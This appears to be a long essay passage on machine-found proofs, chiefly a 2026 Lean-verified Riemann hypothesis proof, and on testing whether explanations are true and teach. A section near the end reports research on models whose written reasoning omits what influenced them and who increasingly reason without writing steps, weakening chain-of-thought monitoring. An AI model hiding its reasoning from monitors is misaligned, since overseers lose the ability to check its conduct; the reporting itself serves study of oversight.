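theorem even_square (n k : ℕ) (h : n = 2 * k) :
    n * n = 2 * (2 * k * k) := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first two lines state the theorem: if n is twice a whole number k, then n² is twice the whole number 2k². The command `rw [h]` replaces n with 2k, and `ring` does the remaining algebra. Lean turns both commands into smaller steps for the kernel to check. The result is certain, but `ring` hides the algebra, which is the one step a student might want to see.

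Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author had in mind. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, for instance, so Lean will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who overlooked this convention could prove a different theorem from the one they intended. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that experienced readers judge an argument partly by its "smell", before they have checked the details. Following the mathematician William Thurston, they say that a good argument gives readers insight into how the conclusion comes about, and which steps are crucial and which are routine. Readers can then guess where else the argument might work, and whether they could repair a small mistake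 in it. A formal proof can be perfect without offering this insight, because the rules of logic don't capture it.

### The four-colour theorem

People have argued about such proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ.

Suppose some maps need a fifth colour, and take one with the fewest regions. It can't contain a region with only three neighbours. If it did, we could shrink that region to nothing, colour the smaller map with four colours and put the region back. Its neighbours use at most three colours, so one is left for it. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated patterns and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them, so four colours are enough for every map.

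The proof's outline is easy to follow, but the computer's part is not. Enayat (2026) recalls in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that anyone could rerun the cases, but no mathematician could realistically read them all. Ludwig Wittgenstein had held that people must be able to survey a proof, meaning recognise and reproduce it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof challenged common assumptions about how proofs give us knowledge.

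Thurston thought in 1994 that the dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. Later events support him. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, which removed any reasonable doubt about the computer's work. Yet Enayat still uses the theorem as his example of a result whose proof certifies it without making clear why it holds.

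In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could settle any problem a mathematician typed in. Like de Regt's oracle, it would always be right. But Rav argued that proofs also contain methods, strategies and connections to other problems, which someone who had only the machine's answers would miss.

### Seventeen million lines

For complex numbers s with a real part above 1, the zeta function is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to every other s except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every other zero has real part 1/2. The zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average pattern. As Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the hypothesis means that the primes never stray far. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems that assume the hypothesis.

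On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released his proof, which he found with Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof checking, puts it at 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines of Lean. A four-page note came with the files but did not contain the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Alpöge considered them unreadable and posted only the Lean version.

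Reading the code nonstop at one line a second would take 201 days. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that an independent checking program accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) The statement goes through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier:

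1. Is the formal statement right? Mathlib already had a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. Since it is older than the proof, nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that it matches Alpöge's theorem exactly.
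4. Is the proof valid? Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The checks ran on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code.

The first question took more work for the other theorems in the release, because Alpöge and Claude had written those statements themselves. The statements extend the hypothesis to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one clause at a time to see what that clause excluded.

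A simple case is the sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3^s + 1/5^s + …, which equals (1 − 1/2^s) ζ(s). It is zero whenever 2^s = 1, which happens at s = 0 and at about ±9.06i, ±18.13i and so on. These zeros all have real part 0. The formal statement excludes them because it covers only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1, and it would be false if it also covered zeros with real part 0.

A statement that covers too little is more dangerous, because Lean may accept a proof of it. Suppose someone had written "between 1 and 2" by mistake. The functions have no zeros there, so the theorem would be true, easy to prove and useless.

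J. L. Nielsen raised a related objection on the day of the release. He wrote that some conditions inside the proof are vacuously true, like "n is even or n is not even." *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines the objection by rebuilding the archive and tracing its dependencies. The theorem stands even if Nielsen is right about these conditions, because its final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and a vacuous condition doesn't let Lean deduce anything new.

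Empty conditions could still mislead a reader. The names that people and AI systems give to definitions don't affect Lean's checks. A condition could have an impressive geometric name and do nothing, and someone looking for the main idea might spend days on it.

Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

### The idea behind the proof

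In his note, Alpöge says he started from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found in 1969. It is a simple way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain curves, where the task is to count the solutions of an equation modulo a prime. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, with each of these zeros counting many times. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted this way, so if the zero at each solution counts 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. If each counted more times, the limit would be lower.

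Differentiating shows whether a zero repeats. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis is about whole numbers, which have no derivative, so it wasn't clear what could take the place of repeated zeros.

The proof uses *theta lifts*, which turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into a form for another. Automorphic forms are functions with so many symmetries that their values in one region determine their values everywhere. Each lift in a chain has the same role as one more repeat of a zero. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians.

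The chain leads to an estimate about primes, which in turn leads to the Riemann hypothesis. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts.

The first part bounds a sum over primes. In the simplest version, we choose a number y, take every power n of a prime p up to y, and add up ln p × (y/n − 1). For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and the sum is 9.11. A smooth formula without primes, y ln y − 1.577y + 1.838, predicts 9.09. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the gap can never be much more than 0.046 × √y, or 0.15 here. Instead of establishing this bound directly, Alpöge's proof shows that certain combinations of such sums never exceed their predictions by more than roughly √x for any x between some number Y and Y^1.5. Such ranges exist for arbitrarily large Y.

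The second part uses this bound to rule out zeros. Every zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the gap between the sum and the prediction, and the zero's real part determines how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6. Since a wave goes up as well as down, an upper limit of y^0.55 is enough to exclude such a zero. The windows have to start arbitrarily late because the wave may start out small. For a zero at 0.6 + 14i, its height would be about y^0.6/100, which exceeds y^0.55 only when y passes about 10⁴⁰.

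The third part is a symmetry that Riemann knew. If s is one of these zeros, so is 1 − s. So if there are no zeros to the right of 1/2, there are none to the left either, and they all have real part 1/2.

According to the atlas, mathematicians understand the second and third parts well, and all the difficulty is in the first. The first part draws on automorphic forms, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. A mathematician who understood it could say, without working through the proof again, what bound a chain half as long would give, or why the method needs so many lifts. Comparing the proof to Stepanov's suggests where the idea came from, but doesn't answer those questions.

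Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had learned much of the surrounding mathematics. He also warned that parts of his timeline paraphrase a summary by Claude and might make no sense. Those parts are post-hoc explanations, since Lean checked the proof but not the summary.

### Twelve days of shortening and explaining

On 21 November Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a 265-page second version from the next day, which he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. This is still progress for readers, because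 thirteen statements in familiar language are easier to study one at a time than 175,187 files.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. Sernau's group also published an edition for people to read, which has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest proof was evidently not the clearest.

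Others wrote accounts in ordinary mathematical language. McBurnett lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shorter proof and Jimmie Adriazola's 73-page account, which lists exactly which steps are taken on trust. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* mentions that AI agents read the compact edition piece by piece.

The most ambitious account, Liu's (2026) *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, is more than 550 pages long. It follows Sernau's arrangement but gives a full proof that relies only on published mathematics and doesn't use the Lean code for any step. Roughly, according to its outline, one section of the first part bounds a certain volume from above with theta lifts, another bounds a determinant from below with arithmetic, and the last turns the comparison into a statement about primes. If the text is correct, a specialist could check the theorem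 without trusting a computer, though it would take a long time.

On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear Jack Thorne, a number theorist who works on automorphic forms and Galois representations, talk about the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the room could barely hold them. The turnout is good evidence that many people want an explanation, but it doesn't show how much they now understand.

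Holtz (2026), *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, appeared the next day. The paper gives a short derivation that needs an average of a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. There are 22 of these between 10,000 and 1,000,000. The sum covers only *inert* primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. (Among numbers of the form a + bi, 3 is inert, but 5 is not, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i).) Holtz shows that sampling so sparsely loses no information about zeros to the right of 1/2. She also restates the remaining estimate in a tidier form that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but acknowledges that the paper does not derive the arithmetic bound it needs.

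| Account | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean code | 17,374,215 lines | Nothing |
| Sernau's compact edition | About 76,000 lines | Nothing |
| Liu's written proof | More than 550 pages | Nothing, by its own account |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
| Adriazola's account | 73 pages | The steps that it lists as taken on trust |
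| Holtz's paper | Short | The arithmetic bound |

So far, only the very long accounts are complete. Holtz and Rubinstein both clarify the route from the estimate to the hypothesis, but mathematicians could already follow that part. An explanation of the estimate itself would be more useful than another shortcut from it to the hypothesis.

The proof is also hard to follow because it uses so many kinds of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compared it with four other Lean proofs by automatically sorting their steps into 35 fields. The steps of Alpöge's proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than in any of the other proofs, and 29% of the links between steps connected different fields. These figures are rough. Zador is not a mathematician and classified the steps by the names in the files, which Lean doesn't check. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,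 an interactive map of the code, used a different automatic method, and its labels agreed with a language model's reading only about half the time. But number theorists who have looked at the argument also say it draws on most of the last 50 years of their subject, and few people know all of that well enough to see the whole argument at once.

There is some evidence that the method can solve new cases. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended it to zeta functions for whole families of number systems, provided that three published theorems are correct. Extending it required working out which parts of the proof carry over. A person who understood the method could have done this, but so could an AI system adapting the code, which would not count as human understanding.

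### A human proof that didn't hold up

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had been working on a separate proof of the same hypothesis by hand. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems within hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready.

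About ninety people then worked with coding agents to translate the draft into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors can be harmless, since authors often misstate a condition and use the right one later. The serious problem was a step that turned out to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which means Masullo's argument assumes what it was meant to prove. The step is now known to be true, but only because Alpöge's proof established the hypothesis.

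People can read the draft, and it may contain useful ideas, but a reader in November couldn't have known which of its 940 pages to trust. Every line of Alpöge's proof is correct, but readers don't know which lines matter.

### Results that were easier to absorb

Other machine-found results from the same autumn have been easier to understand. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods need fewer, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis the time must still grow exponentially. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. The refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic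 also published a refutation. Readers can compare several proofs of one result and look for what they share, as they can with designs pruned in different orders.

The other is the invariant subspace problem. An operator turns vectors into other vectors, as a matrix does, and a subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Every complex matrix of size two or more has an eigenvector, and the line through it is invariant. In infinitely many dimensions, an operator may have no eigenvectors. The operator that shifts (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (0, x₁, x₂, …) has none, but the sequences that begin with 0 still form an invariant subspace. The question was whether every bounded operator on the standard infinite-dimensional space has a closed invariant subspace other than {0} and the whole space.

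On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version. At five pages, the paper is short enough for any specialist to read in full.

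In both cases, as with the Jacobian counterexample, a single object settles the question. People can study an algorithm or an operator separately from the proof, simplify it and try variations. The Riemann hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros, and its proof doesn't provide a single object to study. That may be partly why the proof is harder to absorb, though its length and range surely matter more. Even a short result can need explaining, as the Jacobian counterexample did.

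### From the first proof to the right proof

Terence Tao had anticipated this situation in a lecture in July 2026. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides the work on a problem into five stages:

1. Proof generation: somebody, or something, finds a proof.
2. Verification: people or computers confirm that it is correct.
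3. Exposition: somebody writes it up so that others can follow it.
4. Digestion: other mathematicians accept the result and use it in their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, connected to related results and "given its right proof rather than its first proof".

For the Riemann hypothesis, the second stage took a day. The third is under way, and the fourth has barely begun.

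Tao expects the earlier stages to speed up and backlogs to form at the later ones, a problem he calls proof indigestion. He predicts that AI systems will produce proofs faster than people can verify them, verified proofs faster than anyone can write them up, and papers faster than referees can read them. Most institutions in mathematics, from journals to prizes, are built on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

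He thinks AI will get better at exposition, but he sees a danger in that. In a paper written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often marks a place the author found difficult, and readers learn to slow down there. A text that makes every step look equally easy lacks these signs, so it can be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Human authors can also describe their false starts, while AI companies often keep secret how their systems work.

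Tao considers canonicalization the stage least open to automation, and also the most valuable. His reason is that mathematicians have to agree on which version of a theorem is the natural one and what students should learn. An author can encourage this agreement with good writing but can't decide for them. Canonicalization is also slow, because people find out which proof is the right one partly by using the result for other things.

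This is a good argument that AI can't finish the job alone, but it doesn't show that the stage must stay slow. Much of the work before mathematicians agree is trying out different versions, which AI systems already do. Sernau's group had a much shorter proof within five days. McBurnett finds AI's help with digestion the most hopeful part of the story. If a system can offer fifty reformulations of a theorem, mathematicians still have to choose, but they may find a good one sooner if they are willing to read enough of them.

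Tao quotes Thurston's standard for success in mathematics: "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". By that standard, the fifth stage matters more than the first, which gets nearly all the credit.

### Is an unreadable proof still a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede go further than Tao in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable to serve its purpose.

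They start from what makes mathematics unusual. People know most things because somebody told them, but readers of a proof can in principle go through it and see for themselves that the conclusion follows. In practice, mathematicians often take one another's word for results outside their field, but they could check. Checking requires them to grasp the ideas, which then help them prove other things. If nobody can follow a formal derivation, mathematicians can neither check it themselves nor learn ideas from it. They know that the theorem is true only from a program's output, which is a kind of testimony.

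De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The usual defence of such proofs is that a good one could always be made formal. This treats the formal version as the ideal and the readable version as an approximation to it. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider which of the two they want.

Trusting Lean arguably isn't much like trusting a person, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check, using programs that different people wrote independently. A reader of a 500-page paper also relies on something fallible, their own attention. Masullo's draft was intelligible enough to attract readers, but that did not make it correct. A formal proof now seems to be better evidence that a theorem is true than a proof people can read.

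This reply doesn't address the other half of the argument, because repeating the check gives nobody a new idea. A better answer to that half is that a verified proof is a starting point for understanding. McBurnett calls Alpöge's proof "raw material", and Alpöge described it as only a step. People who study it know they won't find a fatal gap. They can also experiment on it. If someone deletes a lemma or weakens an assumption, Lean will report which later steps fail, much as a simulator shows a physicist the effect of removing a mirror. A reader of an ordinary paper has to work that out by hand.

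Both sides could agree on most of this. The triumph looked empty in November because no human-readable proof existed. If Liu's account holds up, or somebody writes a better one, mathematicians will have used a machine-checked proof, the kind De Toffoli and Duede criticise, to produce the human-readable kind they value.

But that depends on people doing the work, and a certificate may reduce the incentive to do it. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects distilling the ideas in Alpöge's proof to take years. Mathematicians will probably spend those years on the Riemann hypothesis because it is so famous. But Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, and there aren't enough specialists to give each one the same attention.

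## Testing whether an explanation is right and teaches anything

An explanation can be true or useful without being both, so researchers need two kinds of test. A sailor who believes that the stars circle the Earth can still navigate by them. The formal proof of the four color theorem gives a valid reason for every step, but few people have learned much from it. Researchers experiment on the solution to find out whether an explanation is true, and on people to find out whether it teaches anything.

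### Changing the part that is said to matter

A search keeps a solution because of its score, so an explanation that accounts only for the score has passed a weak test. A better test is to use the explanation to predict what will happen if the solution is changed in a way the search never tried, and then make the change.

AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction, are good for practice because readers can check each change by hand. A simplified version in two dimensions starts with the 25 points (x, y) whose coordinates run from 0 to 4, with arithmetic that wraps round at 5, and keeps every point where y + x² is a square. The squares modulo 5 are 0, 1 and 4, so each x allows three values of y, and the set has 15 points. It contains a line in each of the five non-vertical directions.

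The explanation is again completing the square. On a line with slope b, y + x² equals (x + b/2)² + c, where the constant c depends on the line's intercept. If the intercept makes c zero, every point on the line gives a square.

Someone who had seen only this set might explain it differently. Perhaps any 15 of the 25 points contain lines in most directions. Or perhaps symmetry matters, since the negative of every number on the list 0, 1, 4 is also on the list (−1 is 4 modulo 5). All three explanations fit the original set, but they imply different results if we replace the squares with other numbers.

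| Numbers allowed for y + x² | If squares matter | If size matters | If symmetry matters | Directions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4 | Lines | Lines | Lines | All five |
| 0, 1, 2 | Lines | Lines | No lines | All five |
| 0, 2, 3 | No lines | Lines | No change | None |

The list 0, 1, 2 works because it is the squares with 1 added to each, and a line can make up for that by starting one step higher. The list 0, 2, 3 is not a shifted copy of the squares, so no line fits. The search for small sets never scored such replacements, so correctly predicting which ones work is good evidence for the explanation.

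A fourth idea, that consecutive numbers matter, also passes all of these tests. The numbers 4, 0, 1 are consecutive if one counts past 4 back to 0, and so are all their shifted copies. Of the ten possible lists of three numbers, the five that work are exactly the consecutive ones, so no replacement modulo 5 can distinguish this idea from "the squares matter". Modulo 7, however, the squares are 0, 1, 2 and 4, which aren't consecutive. They give lines in all seven directions, while 0, 1, 2, 3 gives none. An explanation may therefore pass every available test only because nobody has looked for a case where a rival explanation predicts a different result.

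Removing a part can be too crude a test. In the four-crystal experiment by Krenn's group, switching off any crystal destroys the entanglement, but that shows only that the experiment needs every crystal. The group's explanation is that the photons are entangled because nothing reveals which crystals emitted them. A sharper test would leave all four crystals on and delay the photons from crystal 1, so that their arrival times reveal their source.

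If the explanation is right, the four photons should still be all horizontal or all vertical after the delay. The difference should appear when one turns the detectors' polarisers by 45 degrees and counts the photons that come out along one of the two diagonals. That number is always even in an ideal version of the original experiment, but it should be odd half the time after the delay.

### When a language model writes the explanation

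A language model can often explain a false result as fluently as a true one, because when it starts from the answer, it needs only a plausible argument that leads there. It also cannot reliably describe how it does its own calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

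That explanation misdescribes how the model did the calculation, but it is still a valid reason why the answer is 95. Someone who wants to know why a theorem is true can likewise check a model's explanation against the theorem and ignore how the model got there. How the model got there matters when people treat its written reasoning as evidence, for example that it derived a formula from the data and didn't just remember it from a textbook. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring a scientific explanation to be connected to the evidence, deduction or experiment that produced the conclusion.

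In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one of the options. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail are poor signs that an explanation is complete.

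The same year, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but warned that the method was imperfect and might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide things there.

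By November the outlook for monitoring models' chains of thought was worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it does write.

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this was already happening. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had managed problems that would take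 such a student about 6 minutes. In the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

A problem that takes a good student 40 minutes can involve many steps, and a model could now leave any of them out of its written reasoning. This doesn't prove that the reasoning it does write down is false. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting particular content when told to, though they have trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

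People can run similar tests on an explanation they have been given. They can ask the model, in a new conversation, to explain something false, such as why the list 0, 2, 3 gives lines in every direction. If it argues just as confidently, its fluency in the true case is not evidence that the explanation is right. They can also change one step of the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer never changes, either the step didn't matter or the model redid it without writing it down. These two cases will be harder to tell apart as models get better at reasoning without writing.

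### Michie's three grades of machine learning

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning, the last of which depends on what people can do afterwards:

- A *weak* learner predicts better as it sees more data.
- A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as rules or a formula.
- An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the data.

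The network that predicted planetary orbits is a weak learner, and a program for symbolic regression is a strong one. Nobody can tell by inspecting a program that it is ultra-strong. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* puts it, the criterion makes explanation an empirical question. To answer it, researchers split people at random into two groups and calculate

explanatory effect = average score with the explanation − average score with examples alone,

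using new cases that neither group has studied. The effect can be negative.

Michie also thought an explanation had to fit a "human window", set by how much a brain can store and compute. According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), his grades informed the three roles Krenn and colleagues later gave AI in science.

### Rules that helped and rules that harmed

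Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues gave the first demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), thirty years after Michie's proposal. They disguised a family tree as an invented branch of chemistry, in which "exothermic" meant "grandparent of". A program called Metagol learned the relation from examples and expressed it as four rules, one for each combination of mother and father.

The participants were 43 students who knew some logic and programming. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rule themselves, one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 out of 7 questions correctly. After seeing Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on a second, similar test. A separate group that saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different. Practice on the first test therefore probably doesn't account for most of the gain.

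The students could now apply the rules but may not have understood what the rules meant. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to name several family relations and answer questions about them. Those who recognised the grandparent relation averaged 6.56 out of 7, while those who misnamed it still averaged 5.04, close to the score of the students who had been given Metagol's rules for the chemistry problem. A test that only asks people to apply a rule may therefore not show whether they understand it.

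Explanations can also make people perform worse. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) found this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning, and the researchers turned these into explanations in text and pictures. They recruited people online and selected 58 with middling scores on a first test. Half received the explanations, and the rest studied only the correct moves.

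| Positions that the player can win in | Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One move | Complete a line | None found |
| Two moves | Threaten two lines at once while the opponent threatens none | Better scores (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Threaten one line, then use the next move to threaten two | Worse scores (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the explanation had no effect. With three kinds of position, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.028 or less about 8% of the time, so the evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for help. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

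Ai and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves more effort than it takes to apply. Completing a line is so obvious that a rule saves no effort. The rule for three moves has seven parts when written out in full, and the participants' own descriptions suggested that they could handle only about two. They may have remembered a fragment of the rule and applied it wrongly. Every rule in the study was correct, so an explanation can pass every test of whether it is true and still do harm.

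People had to adapt these explanations by hand, but in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models write them. Participants had to choose the first test for finding one faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the parts that might be faulty in half. With eight such parts, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits. After the lesson, participants also had to use the idea to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list.

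Of the 144 participants, 40 got no explanation, 62 got one written by language models, and 42 got a short one written by an expert. The three groups did not differ significantly on any task. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, the expert's explanation raised scores on circuits by about one standard deviation, but the generated ones didn't help. The researchers call this second result exploratory because they found it by looking at subgroups.

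Language models had also judged the explanations beforehand. They preferred the generated ones to hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier studies, apparently because the generated ones had more context and detail. Some explanations they rated highly ignored how the circuit was connected, a critical error that the researchers caught by reading them. The models in the study, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now. Newer ones may well write better lessons, but a high rating from another model wouldn't show that they do.

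### Did Go players learn or copy?

Go offers a much larger test, with no lessons and no researchers present. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game it played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above, and players learn to play it only on the third or fourth line.

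A later version, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. David Silver, who worked on both programs, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that top players now study the program's sequences and use them as the new standard.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

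That could reflect understanding or memory. A professional can memorise a program's reply to a common opening and play it without knowing why it's good. A move that is new to human games can still be a copy of one a program played in training. The study also used a program to score players, so copying the habits of a similar program would raise a player's score. The programs became available to everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparable group of professionals without them.

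Good moves alone don't show that a player understands the game. Weinreich recalls a trick in which a chess novice plays two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice will win one game and lose the other, or draw both, without understanding either.

A better test would use positions that players can't have studied. Suppose an opponent leaves a well-known sequence by making an odd mistake. A player who has memorised the sequence has nothing to go on, while one who knows what each move was for can work out how to punish the mistake. Researchers could compare how well players respond to such mistakes before and after 2016. Until somebody does, the study is good evidence that professionals learned from the programs, but weak evidence about what they learned. (The four grandmasters who solved AlphaZero's chess puzzles leave the same doubt on a smaller scale.)

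### Thinking that one understands

Asking people whether they understand is not a good substitute for a test. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

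Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could spread this illusion through science, along with two others. They warn that this could lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". In the second illusion, researchers believe they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only the ones that suit their AI tools. In the third, they treat a tool as objective and forget that it reflects its training data and the views of the people who made it.

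This argument draws on what is known about people in general, and Messeri and Crockett didn't test it on scientists using AI. It is still plausible, because following a clear explanation feels much like being able to produce it. Readers can easily check whether they can produce the explanation by closing the document and writing it out from memory.

### Explaining a paper on camera

Similarly, every paper for the 2027 meeting of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

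STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

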